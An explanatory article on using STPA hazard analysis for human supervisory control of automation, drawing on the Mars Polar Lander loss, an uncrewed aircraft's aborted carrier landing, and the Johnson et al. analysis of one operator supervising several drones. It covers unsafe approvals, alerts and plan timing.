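# Using STPA to analyse human supervision of autonomous systems in early design

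## Supervisory control and how STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out how a system could injure people, destroy equipment or fail in its mission, ideally while they can still change the design. They look for ways that control of the system might go wrong, whereas older methods mostly involve looking for parts that might fail. The controller can be a program, a person or an organisation. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) based STPA on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which losses come from inadequate control of a system's behaviour. STPA is the procedure for applying that model's assumptions to a design.

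Many systems now divide control between software and a person who watches over it, an arrangement engineers call supervisory control. A driver steering by hand has direct control, continuously watching the lane, turning the wheel and correcting based on the result. Under supervisory control, a computer does this, while the person sets its goals, checks on it from time to time and steps in when something seems wrong. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, trace the name to an analogy with an office, where a boss gives general directives and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary.

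The same report gives a strict and a loose definition of supervisory control. In the strict sense, the computer closes its own control loop through sensors and effectors, so it can act on new information with only blanket authorisation from the supervisor. In the loose sense, it may only condense data for a display or expand a broad command into detailed ones. The simplest case in the report is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" to override the automatic closing.

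Sheridan and Hennessy describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. The work is intermittent and relies more on judgement than on hand-eye coordination. But the supervisor cannot follow everything that happens in the system, and sees the process only through the computer. Whether the supervisor intervenes therefore depends on how trustworthy the automation appears, which may not match how trustworthy it is. The workshop's members called themselves "neophytes" at designing such systems.

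### An accident with no broken part

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, and nobody received a signal from it after its descent. Its engines were meant to slow the descent and shut off at touchdown, which a magnetic sensor on each of its three legs was supposed to detect, according to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. According to Leveson and Thomas's STPA handbook (2018), the legs unfolded during the descent and the movement produced a false sensor signal, which the software registered as touchdown, so it cut the engines about 40 metres up.

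Engineers expected the legs to produce such noise, but the software requirements did not mention it. Leveson and Thomas say the requirements may have omitted it because the software was not supposed to be running at that point, although its programmers had started it early to even out the processor load. Each decision looks reasonable on its own. Thomas (2024) concludes in *STPA Introduction* that every component performed exactly as designed.

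That conclusion is slightly too simple. *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), from JPL, the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, expresses little doubt that premature engine shutdown was the cause, but the review board had no data from the descent and could not exclude other causes. The report also found that the software had not behaved as intended. Before the landing, a fault-tree analysis, one of the older methods, had listed a premature touchdown signal, but the team that drew up the tree dropped the matter because the contractor's description of the software and its testing left them with no concerns.

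The older method therefore identified the event but missed how working parts could cause it. The analysis also came late, because JPL formed the team after losing a sister spacecraft in September 1999, when the lander had been in flight for eight months. These corrections don't change the main point of the example, which is that no part wore out or broke and the flaw was a missing requirement.

### The control loop

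STAMP models a system as a set of control loops, usually arranged in a hierarchy. In each loop, a controller sends control actions to a controlled process through actuators and receives feedback through sensors. The controller has a control algorithm, which selects the next action, and a process model, which contains what the controller currently treats as true, such as that the aircraft is descending or the car is in Park. In software, the process model consists of stored values. In a person, it is called a mental model, and the control algorithm is a procedure or a decision-making habit.

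The lander fits this picture. It was still in the air when the feedback indicated touchdown and the process model changed to "on the ground". The algorithm then cut the engines, which would have been the correct action if the lander had been on the ground.

Thomas borrows four conditions for effective control from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a way to find out the state of the process, and a model of it. The lander's software had a goal and could affect the engines, but it lacked a dependable way of detecting whether the lander was on the ground or in the air.

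### The four steps

In the first step of STPA, the stakeholders name the losses they will not accept, such as death or injury, a damaged vehicle or a failed mission. The analysts then identify hazards, which are states of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. For example, "aircraft violate minimum separation" is a hazard, but "brake failure" is a cause because it describes only one part of the system. Starting from causes makes it easy to overlook the less obvious ones. Designers must also have some control over a hazard, so a chemical plant's release of toxic gas can be a hazard but the wind direction cannot. Leveson and Thomas advise listing no more than seven to ten hazards in most cases and inverting each one into a constraint, such as "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation".

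The second step of STPA is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. The diagram places controllers above whatever they control, so commands point down and feedback points up. It shows functions and leaves hardware for later. For example, it shows that a remote pilot can send flight commands to a drone, but not the button, radio and satellite that carry them. An arrow means only that a channel will exist, not that the message will arrive or that anyone will obey the command. Sometimes drawing the diagram is enough to reveal a flaw, such as two controllers who can send conflicting commands to the same component and have no way to notice.

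In **step 3**, the analysts identify unsafe control actions by asking in what context each control action would lead to a hazard. A control action can lead to a hazard in four ways, which Leveson and Thomas illustrate with an airliner's wheel brakes. An automatic controller applies the brakes, and the crew can switch that controller off.

| Type of unsafe control action | Automatic brake controller: "brake" | Flight crew: "switch the controller off" |
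|---|---|---|
| Not given | No braking after landing, although the system is armed | Crew leave it on when the brakes behave abnormally |
| Given | Braking during a normal takeoff | Crew switch it off when they need anti-skid and it is working normally |
| Wrong time or order | Braking starts too late after touchdown | Crew switch it off before automatic braking has finished |
| Wrong duration | Braking stops before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed | Not applicable: the command has no duration |

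Analysts ask the same four questions about the person's commands as about the program's. Leveson and Thomas call the four categories behind these questions provably complete, with subcategories for commands that are too strong, too weak or in the wrong direction. Their claim covers only the categories, and analysts may still miss contexts in which a command is dangerous.

A well-formed unsafe control action (UCA) has five parts: the controller, the type, the control action, the context and a link to the hazard. An example is "Autobrake / provides / the brake command / during a normal takeoff / [insufficient acceleration]". The context must be the true state of the world, so "Autobrake brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" is badly formed. The wrong belief is one possible cause among several and belongs in the next step. Analysts also cannot remove a UCA because a safeguard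 exists, since STPA is a worst-case analysis and the safeguard may not work. Each UCA is then inverted to give a constraint on a controller, such as "Autobrake must not brake during a normal takeoff".

**Step 4: loss scenarios.** Here the analysts explain how each UCA could come about, and how a safe command could fail to take effect. The 2018 handbook offers lists of causes to consider, among them flawed algorithms, wrong process models, missing feedback and failed actuators. Practitioners found this step loose by comparison with the strict grammar of UCAs, and beginners got stuck. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, responded with a more structured procedure. It sorts scenarios into four classes according to where in the loop things go wrong, and the analyst fills in a template for each. For the lander, the UCA is "the thruster controller disables the engines while the lander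 is in the air", and the templates give:

- **Class 1, unsafe controller behaviour.** The touchdown input correctly shows that the lander is in the air, and the controller disables the engines anyway.
- **Class 2, unsafe feedback.** The lander is in the air, and the touchdown input does not show it.
- **Class 3, unsafe control path.** The controller does not send the command, but the engines receive it, perhaps from another controller or from a delayed earlier message.
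- **Class 4, unsafe process behaviour.** The engines receive no such command and stop all the same, for instance because the propellant has run out.

The analysts look for remedies while the scenarios are still this abstract. Class 1 on its own suggests a rule that the software must never cut the engines without an active landing indication, and Thomas notes that the real software lacked this rule. The analysts then refine each scenario with more design detail and look for remedies again.

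The refinement can be quite mechanical. In Class 2, for example, if a working sensor reports touchdown, its input must have been a vibration above some threshold. The specialists then look for events that could shake the legs that hard in flight, such as leg deployment or the parachute opening. The team might then have the software ignore touchdown signals until late in the descent or filter out brief ones, or they might choose a sensor that does not respond to vibration.

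It is easier to find this path when one knows how the mission ended. Systems whose flaws nobody knew beforehand would provide better evidence. Thomas lists fourteen applications from 2016 to 2024, in nuclear power, aviation, cars, spacecraft and software, and reports that in every one the procedure found critical scenarios that earlier work had missed. Thomas is summarising his own method, though other people carried out several of the applications as theses or company projects. He also concedes that the extra rules take longer to teach, and that it is unclear whether the analysis itself takes longer.

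### Two controllers and an aborted landing

The lander had one controller and no one to overrule it. Supervisory control adds a second controller, which makes possible a kind of accident that the lander could not have had. Bowers and Thomas's *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* describes a hypothetical case in which an autonomous controller is landing an uncrewed aircraft while a remote operator supervises. The aircraft is of the X-47B type, which can land on an aircraft carrier by itself.

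The autonomous controller can abort the landing, which would be unsafe in some contexts, such as when fuel is short. One unsafe control action (UCA) is therefore "the autonomous controller aborts the landing when fuel is too low". The analyst then asks why the controller might do this.

Its algorithm has a sensible rule to abort at once if the crosswind is too strong. It has no measurement of the crosswind at the landing site, because the designers considered one redundant. Instead it uses sideslip, the extent to which the aircraft is moving sideways through the air, which it reads while still at altitude. Sideslip is high there, so the process model contains "crosswind too high to land" and the aircraft aborts.

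The operator has a command for this emergency that forces the aircraft to land. The matching UCA is that the operator does not use it when fuel is too low. The analysts again ask why. The operator can see that fuel is low, and a report from the ground gives the crosswind as acceptable. The aircraft's feedback does not include crosswind, and the aircraft did not take crosswind into account when it confirmed that it would land. Everything on the console suggests that the aircraft is about to land, so the operator sees no reason to force it.

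The aircraft then aborts the landing without warning. The supervisor's obvious response is to request the landing again, but the aircraft aborts again for the same reason. This delays the override, and the aircraft uses up fuel in the meantime.

Neither controller is broken. The sideslip reading may be accurate, the software follows its rule, and the operator draws the natural conclusion from the available reports. But their process models disagree about the crosswind at the landing site, and no feedback path would reveal the disagreement to either of them. The operator is right about the wind but wrong about how the aircraft will respond to it. The software's process model contains the wrong crosswind, and its designers gave it no way to detect the error.

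Bowers and Thomas find the resulting gaps throughout the diagram, in the software, the feedback and the operator's procedure. The software treats sideslip at altitude as equivalent to crosswind on the ground, aborts before the aircraft is low enough to get a better reading, and ranks crosswind against low fuel as though conditions would not change. The aircraft receives no feedback about wind on the ground, and the operator receives no warning of the abort. A team could fix the problem in several places, but some changes, such as adding a crosswind reading to the data link, are easy only while the design is still open.

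### Why it suits shared control, and why it can start early

If two separate teams had reviewed this aircraft, the software team would have found that the code met its specification. The human factors team, checking the console and the training, might well have found a competent operator with clear displays. They could both have missed the danger, which lies in the assumptions each controller makes about the other. STPA puts the operator and the software in the same diagram, each with a process model, so analysts can record these assumptions and compare them.

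This equal treatment reduces the human to a process model and a decision rule, a simplification that later work has extended to cover how people form and revise their beliefs. Even the simple model keeps analysts from accepting "operator error" as an explanation. They treat the error as an unsafe control action (UCA) and have to explain why it would have made sense to the person at the time.

The same abstraction lets the analysis begin before any components exist. According to Leveson and Thomas, it needs at least one controller, one control action and one controlled process. For the uncrewed aircraft, analysts could start knowing only that the software can abort a landing and that the operator can force one, even if nobody has chosen a radio or a fuel gauge. They add sensors and actuators to the diagram only in step 4, and can mark undecided numbers as "to be determined".

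Much of the missing design can come out of the analysis. Leveson and Thomas derive the feedback a controller needs from its responsibilities. If a brake controller is responsible for pulsing the brakes in a skid, its process model must include whether the aircraft is skidding, so it needs something like wheel speed as an input. Similarly, an operator responsible for overriding a bad abort must know that an abort is coming and why, which gives the team a requirement for the display before they design it. An early analysis will have gaps, so the team has to return to it as the design develops.

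### What FMEA and fault trees need

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) works from the bottom up. Analysts list the components, ask how each one could fail, and trace the effects on the rest of the system. A fault tree works from the top down, starting with an unwanted event, such as a crash, and branching into the combinations of events that could cause it. All the events below an AND gate must happen to cause the event above it, but any one event below an OR gate is enough. If analysts have probabilities for the lowest events, they can calculate the probability of the top one. For two independent events with probabilities p and q, an AND gate gives p × q and an OR gate gives p + q − pq.

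Both methods therefore need a list of components or functions and how each can fail, and the numerical versions also need failure rates. An early concept has few of these. A team can start with functions instead of components, but Thomas points out that a list of functions that might fail does not reveal a function nobody thought to include.

The arithmetic also assumes that failures are independent. Thomas imagines a lander assessment in which the software requires all three touchdown sensors to agree, so falsely detecting a landing would take three simultaneous sensor failures, with a probability of one in a billion. This is the probability if each sensor independently fails once in a thousand descents. But the legs can trigger all three sensors together as they unfold, without any sensor failing.

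Leveson and Thomas describe a manufacturer that had calculated its aircraft batteries would vent once in ten million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned in service within two weeks in 2013. A separate system was supposed to clear any smoke, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered it. Leveson and Thomas also argue that a failure rate means little for software or people, because neither fails at random in the way a worn bearing does.

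This description of the older methods comes from advocates of a rival method and is somewhat harsh. The lander's own fault tree included the false touchdown, so a skilled team can put more than broken parts into a tree. The assumptions hold well enough for hardware that wears out, as Leveson and Thomas accept. Side-by-side comparisons can test whether STPA finds more in practice.

### A standard since 2025

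STPA had handbooks and courses but no cross-industry standard until 25 March 2025, when SAE International published J3307, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries*. The 42-page standard defines the terms, steps and deliverables of an analysis. Companies may use it to address contractual or regulatory requirements for safety assessment, and a government customer can require STPA in a contract and cite the standard to define what the work must include. Its scope includes site reliability engineering, where the controlled process may consist entirely of data.

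*The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (Vernacchia, 2025) describes how J3307 was developed. Vernacchia chaired the task force, which drew on practitioners from more than 47 companies over five years. J3307 sets out what an analysis must contain, and a companion document, J3187, recommends how to carry it out. For each sub-step, J3307 lists objectives, activities and required work products, so an outsider can check whether a team has completed them. It is harder to check how well the team did the work, and because STPA practitioners wrote the standard, it is not evidence that STPA finds more than other methods.

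J3307 also advises practitioners to keep up with improvements to the method, and Vernacchia gives Thomas's new procedure for step 4 as an example.

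## One operator supervising several drones

The remote operator in the aborted-landing example watched one aircraft, but armed forces and delivery companies want one person to watch several. That requires giving the software most of the flying and leaving the person with larger decisions, such as whether to accept a plan. *Hazard Analysis for Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Johnson, Kopeikin and colleagues, 2021) applies STPA to this arrangement without a particular product in mind. Its examples come from a larger analysis in Johnson's MIT thesis, *STPA Hazard Analysis of Human Supervisory Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerials Systems* (2021). The demonstration comes from people who already favour the method. Leveson supervised the thesis and co-wrote the paper, and a US Army analysis centre that employs another co-author supported the research.

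### How many drones can one person handle?

Johnson and colleagues begin with earlier research, which found that one person can control four or five vehicles but can supervise around 12. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared the simulator studies available at the time. The figure of 12 is less encouraging than it sounds, because the vehicles in the study behind it were Tomahawk cruise missiles. A missile flies fast and does not come back, so the operator has little time to do more than give it a goal.

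Their comparison links the number of vehicles one operator can supervise to how much the software may do without asking. Under management by consent, the software proposes an action and waits for approval. Under management by exception, it announces an action and carries it out unless the operator vetoes it in time. Where operators had some help with navigation and approved mission plans themselves, the studies converged on four or five vehicles. The number rose to between eight and twelve only when the software could navigate or act without waiting for consent. In most of these studies, experts judged whether the operators were coping by watching them. A model that also penalised missed targets and delays gave an optimum of two to four vehicles, and performance fell off beyond about five.

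Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, tried to calculate the limit. They started with a formula called fan-out, which other researchers had developed for ground robots:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone can run for 600 seconds alone and then needs 80 seconds of attention. One person could then handle 600 ÷ 80 + 1 = 8.5 drones. But the formula assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help, which people don't do. Cummings and Mitchell therefore added the time a drone spends waiting:

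fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the same drone waits 220 seconds on average, the result falls to 600 ÷ 300 + 1 = 3.

In an experiment to measure real waits, 12 participants each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. An interaction took 82 seconds on average, and a drone queued behind another waited 35 seconds. A drone waited 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed that it needed help. Including these waits lowered the operator's estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The reduction was 36% even with the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

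Only three people used each version of the software, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so these times in seconds should not be applied to a real mission. Their ordering is more useful: operators lost far more time by failing to notice a problem than by having too many problems at once.

Some operators now supervise several drones as part of their ordinary work. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a profile in MIT Technology Review, a pilot for the delivery company Flytrex in Texas watches up to 10 drones at once. The pilot does not fly them but can take over, and once brought one back when the wind picked up seconds after takeoff. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations, reports that US rules still require a waiver before one person may operate more than one small drone at a time. It also describes two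 programmes at DARPA, the US defence research agency. In one, one commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS. The other concerned teams of up to 250 air and ground robots.

Knowing how many drones one operator can supervise helps with staffing, but a designer also needs to know what happens when the operator falls behind and which part of the system to change. STPA can help answer both questions.

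### Losses and hazards

Johnson and colleagues analyse a system in which an operator states what the mission should achieve. Software then works out a course of action for the whole group of drones, and the operator approves or denies it. The analysts do not restrict the environment or who the operator is.

They name three losses: a failed mission, death or permanent disabling injury, and loss of or damage to the drones or other equipment. They publish three of their hazards, each with the losses it could cause:

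- **Unfinished mission.** The drones do not complete their objectives and tasks, which could cause a failed mission, or death or injury.
- **Structural damage.** The structural integrity of a drone is violated, which could cause loss of or damage to equipment.
- **Wrong separation.** The drones violate a minimum or maximum separation standard, which could cause all three losses.

Drones may collide if they fly too close together, but the last hazard also includes a maximum distance because they may no longer be able to work as a team if they drift too far apart.

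This list is somewhat rough. The first hazard almost restates the first loss, instead of describing a state that leads to it. The second hazard is linked only to equipment damage, although a drone that breaks up over a busy road could injure someone. These links matter because engineers will judge the importance of a recommendation by tracing it back to a loss. If nobody has linked structural damage to injury, a recommendation that prevents such damage may look like only a way of saving money.

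### The control structure

The control structure has three levels of controllers above the drone's physical subsystems. The fleet controller is the planning software, and Johnson and colleagues do not decide where it runs.

| Controller | Responsibilities | Commands sent down | Feedback received | Models it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | State the mission's intent; ensure that the system's actions fit the objectives | Mission intent; approve or deny a plan | Proposed plan; fleet health and status | Fleet controller; drones; environment and mission |
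| Fleet controller | Monitor the operator's inputs, the drones, the environment and the mission; coordinate the drones; deliver approved plans | Mission tasks | Drone health and status | Drones; environment and mission |
| Flight controller on a drone | Control position, attitude and trajectory; run the mission equipment; carry out assigned tasks | Flight, propulsion and mission-system commands | Subsystem health and status | Its own drone; environment and mission |

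Even at this level, an analyst can compare each controller's responsibilities with its feedback. The operator has to ensure that the system's actions fit the mission's objectives. After approving a plan, the operator would therefore need to know which plan the drones are flying, how far they have got, and whether anything has changed since the approval. In the diagram, the operator receives a proposed plan and the fleet's health and status. The "health and status" feedback might not reveal that a healthy drone is carrying out an obsolete plan.

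A second gap in the right-hand column is that the fleet controller has no model of the operator, although the operator has a model of the fleet controller. The fleet controller monitors the operator's inputs, so it can detect when somebody presses "approve", but nothing in the diagram lets it detect that the operator is halfway through reading a plan or busy with something else. Johnson and colleagues do not remark on this gap, but it helps to explain one of their scenarios, in which the software keeps replacing plans before anyone can finish reviewing them.

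### Three ways to get an approval wrong

The analysts next take each command through the four types of unsafe control action (UCA). They publish the results for "approve the plan".

If the operator does not approve a plan that would meet the flight or mission objectives, the drones may continue with an older plan or have none. If the operator approves a plan that does not meet the objectives, the software will carry it out anyway. If the operator approves a good plan too late, the plan may no longer meet them. Johnson and colleagues link each of these UCAs to all three hazards. For example, a late approval might send two drones through the same airspace after one has fallen behind schedule.

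Johnson and colleagues rule out the fourth type, wrong duration, because approval is a discrete command, like the flight crew's command to switch off the automatic brakes.

Leaving out the duration type is reasonable if the analysis treats approval as a click. But approval could also be a permission that stays in force until the drones finish the task or somebody withdraws it. The duration type would then apply, because the permission could remain in force after conditions have changed or run out before the drones have finished. A team designing approvals that expire after a set time would need to analyse them this way.

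There is some evidence that operators approve bad plans. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues describe a simulator study in which operators got used to accepting the software's proposals, which were usually correct. With more automation, they destroyed more objects that were not targets. The researchers call this automation bias, which means relying on the software too much and no longer checking it.

A team that switches from management by consent to management by exception, perhaps to let one person supervise more drones, has to repeat this step, because the operator's command is now "veto the plan". If an overloaded operator does nothing, a good plan is held up under management by consent, but a bad plan goes ahead under management by exception. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues give the example of the US Army's Patriot missile system, which used management by exception in the Iraq war and gave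 its operators about 15 seconds to veto. It shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The displays were confusing and often wrong, and the operators had too little training on a very complex system.

### How an approval comes too late

Johnson and colleagues trace three loss scenarios, which they call causal scenarios, from the late approval. They use these scenarios to write design recommendations and questions for the designers to answer.

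In the first scenario, **a plan becomes urgent and nobody tells the operator**. The plan was not urgent when the fleet controller sent it, so the operator reasonably left it for later. A change in the mission or the environment then made it urgent, but the operator still believes there is plenty of time because the designers did not provide an alert for this case.

The analysts recommend a feedback mechanism that alerts the operator when a task becomes time-sensitive. They do not specify how the alert should work or how feedback for urgent tasks should differ from feedback for other tasks. To warn of a deadline, the software would have to keep estimating how long each waiting plan will stay valid. The fleet controller's list of responsibilities does not include this task, which would be easier to add before programmers have built the planner.

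Unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, which is some reason to take this scenario seriously. But participants sometimes missed things that were on the screen, such as a drone flying into a threat area. An alert on a crowded display could meet the recommendation and still go unnoticed, so the open question of how to alert the operator is probably the harder part.

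The second scenario is **replanning faster than the operator can review**. The fleet controller updates its proposal so often that each new version arrives before the operator has finished assessing the last. The software might be doing exactly what its designers wanted, since responding quickly to new information seems like a good quality in a planner. The problem arises from combining fast replanning with a person who has to approve each result.

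Johnson and colleagues recommend that the system never enter a state in which constant updates prevent the operator from giving input. They do not say how to achieve this. The fleet controller could freeze a plan while the operator reads it, highlight what has changed, or replace the plan only when the improvement is large. Each option has a drawback. If the software freezes a plan, for example, the operator may approve one that is already out of date according to the software's own data. The analysts therefore insist on repeating STPA after each design change to check that the change has not introduced a new hazard.

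An experiment can show when replanning becomes too frequent for the operator, but a diagram cannot. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart studied how faster automated replanning affects the performance and workload of a person supervising a network of vehicles.

In the third scenario, **the plan goes stale between approval and execution**. Johnson and colleagues give five possible reasons:

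- The operator can approve plans in advance, or far ahead of the time they will take effect.
- Interference or a degraded system delays the command on its way to the drone.
- The operator cannot change a plan after approving it.
- The fleet controller produced a plan that was not feasible.
- The system cannot detect changes that invalidate an approved plan.

The published examples do not include a separate recommendation for this scenario, but the questions listed under the replanning recommendation apply well. They cover who is responsible for checking that a command is still appropriate if there is a gap between approval and execution, who keeps track of completed tasks, and when an operator may approve a plan in advance. More formal procedures exist for turning scenarios into requirements, but here an analyst could invert the last of the five reasons: the system must detect when an approved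 plan has become invalid and must not execute it. The designers would then have to decide whether the fleet controller or the drone makes this check, given that a drone out of radio contact can only rely on its own.

"Approved too late" is an awkward heading for this third scenario, because the operator may have approved the plan promptly. An approval given far in advance is, if anything, too early. A slow radio link is a problem in the control path. An infeasible plan was wrong from the start, so that case belongs with the approval of bad plans. Johnson and colleagues do allow a scenario to trace to more than one UCA, but the classification still matters, because a team that reads "too late" may train operators to decide faster, which would not fix a slow link.

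### A timing calculation with invented numbers

Johnson and colleagues give no times for their scenarios. The small calculation below uses only invented figures to show how a team could turn those scenarios into numbers to design for.

Start the clock when the fleet controller proposes a plan. The operator takes *a* seconds to notice it and *r* seconds to review it, and another *d* seconds pass between the approval and the drones acting on it. The plan stays valid for *V* seconds, and the software replaces it with a new proposal after *P* seconds if nobody has approved it by then. Two conditions must hold:

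- *a* + *r* ≤ *P*, so that the operator can finish the review before a new plan arrives.
- *a* + *r* + *d* ≤ *V*, so that the plan is still valid when the drones act on it.

| Case (invented, in seconds) | Notice *a* | Review *r* | Delay *d* | Replaced after *P* | Valid for *V* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 25 | 5 | 45 | 60 | Drones act at 40, with 20 to spare |
| Plan becomes urgent, no alert | 10 | 25 | 5 | 45 | 30 | Drones act at 40, which is 10 too late |
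| Plan becomes urgent, with alert | 2 | 20 | 5 | 45 | 30 | Drones act at 27, with 3 to spare |
| Fast replanning | 10 | 25 | 5 | 20 | 60 | New plan arrives at 20, but the review would end at 35 |
| Slow link | 10 | 25 | 30 | 45 | 60 | Drones act at 65, which is 5 too late |

In the fast-replanning case, the operator never approves a plan, even though each one would have stayed valid for a minute. The review alone takes 25 seconds and a new plan arrives every 20, so noticing plans faster would not help. The designers have to slow the replanning, keep the plan fixed during review or make it quicker to read. In the slow-link case, the operator makes no mistake and approves the plan with 25 seconds of validity left.

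With the alert, the drones act on the urgent plan in time, but only because the hypothetical operator also reads faster once warned. If the review still took 25 seconds, the drones would act at 32 seconds, two seconds after the deadline. A team could use a calculation like this to find out early that an alert is not enough, and that the operator also needs a shorter summary of the plan or the drones need a safe action to take while they wait.

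The normal case can also fail if the fleet controller sends two separate plans at the same moment and the operator reads them one after the other. The operator would finish the second review at 60 seconds, after the software had replaced that plan. Even without the replacement, the drones would not act on it until 65 seconds, after it had expired. A single plan for the whole fleet avoids the queue, but takes longer to read as the fleet grows.

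Using average times would make such a calculation too optimistic. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, interactions lasted 82 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 58, so many took much longer. Since STPA considers worst cases, the team should assume a slow review, a bad link and a short-lived plan at the same time, and check whether the drones have a safe fallback when the conditions are not met.

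### What the counts mean

The full analysis produced 130 loss scenarios, 65 design recommendations and 64 questions. Analysts derived these from a diagram with only three levels of controllers and a few arrows, at a stage when a design team may have little else to examine. The recommendations also carry labels that link them to their scenarios, which is probably more useful to a project than the totals, because an engineer who wants to remove an alert can look up why it is there.

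The totals are hard to interpret because they depend on how finely the analysts divide their findings. The stale-plan scenario contains five reasons, which another team might have recorded as five scenarios. In the paper, Johnson and colleagues do not rank the scenarios by severity or likelihood, or report how many were already known to drone designers. They also don't compare their list with one from a second team or another method. The total of 130 therefore does not measure how complete the analysis is, or how much safer a drone system would become if its designers followed all 65 recommendations.

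An early analysis should produce open questions like these 64. The question of who checks that an approved plan is still appropriate, for example, takes little work to answer while the fleet controller is only a box on a diagram. If nobody asks it, the fleet controller's programmers may assume that the drone checks, and the drone's programmers may assume that the fleet controller does.

### Simulation in early design

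Johnson and colleagues think that research on supervising several drones relies too heavily on simulation. They accept that simulation is important but argue that it should not be the only tool in early development, because it reveals only what the experimenters set out to test. Simulations also tend to assume fixed configurations, few adverse conditions, simplified dynamics and reliable automation. Real missions will bring situations that nobody simulated, and the software may handle them badly.

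They also complain that design teams often work on control algorithms and human factors separately, combining them only after the initial design. This separation could have hidden the danger in the aborted landing. It could also hide the problem of a planner that updates plans faster than the operator can keep up, because fast updates would score well in a test of the planner alone, and a test of the display with a slow planner would go smoothly.

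Cummings and Mitchell's experiment has some of the limits that the STPA analysts describe. It used four identical drones with independent tasks, and when participants asked for a later deadline, the answer always took five seconds. Finding out what happens when a message takes a minute, or when two drones' plans conflict, would require a different experiment, and someone would first have to think of the question. The researchers also had to build four versions of a working interface before they could test anyone, whereas an STPA team can start with the diagram.

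But the same experiment also revealed a problem that analysts working from a diagram would probably have missed. One version of the software predicted when several drones would need attention at once, highlighted those periods and suggested how to spread the work. Participants using it became fixated on perfecting the schedule and lost track of what the drones were doing. In the busier sessions, drones waited in the queue significantly longer than they did with a plain timeline. A hazard analysis can identify that an overloaded operator needs help, and an analyst would probably recommend help of this kind, but people have to use it before anyone knows whether it works.

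STPA can suggest what to simulate, such as a plan that becomes urgent while the operator is busy elsewhere, and the simulation can measure the review times and missed alerts that the diagram does not include. ASSURE (2021), a research alliance working for the US Federal Aviation Administration, studied the supervision of several drones through a literature review, modelling and simulations with human operators. Its results could help supply the numbers missing from an analysis like Johnson's.

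Johnson also makes the stronger claim in the thesis abstract that no traditional hazard analysis technique can provide recommendations for the early stages of development. This goes too far, since an early FMEA of functions will produce some recommendations, even if it misses a function that nobody listed, such as checking whether an approved plan is still valid.

### What the abstract model leaves out

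The results are expected to apply to a wide range of systems because the model describes no particular drone. This generality also means that the diagram does not yet include many things that could go wrong. It has a single operator, for example, whereas Cummings, Bruni and colleagues point out that operators never manage several vehicles in isolation and are part of a larger team. The diagram has no air traffic control and no second operator taking over at the end of a shift, and it does not show how several controllers would share authority over the same drone. It also shows the drones as one block, which leaves out any messages they exchange.

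The most surprising omission from Johnson and colleagues' published diagram is manual control. The operator can only state the mission's intent and approve or deny plans, with no command for taking over a drone or cancelling a plan after approving it. Yet Johnson and colleagues warn in their introduction that an operator may have to override the automation and return to lower-level control, which could cause overload if the designers have not planned for it.

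A company like Flytrex, whose pilots train to take over a drone, would have to add the takeover command to its analysis and ask the usual questions about it. Suppose the operator takes over one of ten drones in a gust of wind. The other nine keep flying, and their plans keep arriving for approval. The team has to decide whether the software may approve those plans itself, make the drones wait, or pass the plans to a colleague. That decision affects the software, the display and the number of people on a shift, so the team would want to make it before settling any of those.

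Johnson and colleagues do not report testing their recommendations on a built system, and Johnson's thesis abstract says only that they will help "if applied". Some of the recommendations would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could take a simulator like Cummings and Mitchell's, let some plans become urgent while they wait for approval, and give half the participants the recommended alert. If both groups approved the same number of plans too late, the designers would still need to work out how to alert the operator.

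## Automated parking and why a human supervisor gives the wrong command

An operator may miss an alert, or may notice it and misunderstand it. These cases need different remedies, because a louder alert might help an operator who missed it but would probably only annoy one who misunderstood it. An analyst using basic STPA can record either case as a wrong mental model and stop there, which identifies the part of the control loop that went wrong but doesn't explain how a sensible person came to hold the wrong belief.

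In the MIT thesis *Engineering for Humans*, France (2017) finds that basic STPA gives analysts little guidance on why people behave as they do, and sets out to fill this gap. Earlier researchers had tried to add such guidance, but no easy method was widely accepted.

Thornberry (2014) made one of those earlier attempts in *Extending the Human Controller Methodology in Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, adding two categories of causes for human controllers to make five in all. One is flawed detection and interpretation of feedback, which covers both of the operators above. The other is "inappropriate affordance of action". An affordance is what an object seems to let a person do, as a handle looks like something to pull, so the shape of a control can be enough to mislead an operator. Thornberry used the categories to extend an existing STPA of the In-Trail Procedure, a proposed airspace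 manoeuvre, and found more causes and some new unsafe control actions (UCAs). Some of the gain may have come from analysing the same system a second time.

### Three questions about the person

France's model divides the human controller into three parts, and analysts ask a question about each:

- How did the operator choose which control action to perform? Skill, goals and time pressure all matter here.
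- What does the operator know or believe about the system?
- How did the operator come to believe it? The answer may lie in feedback, training or past experience.

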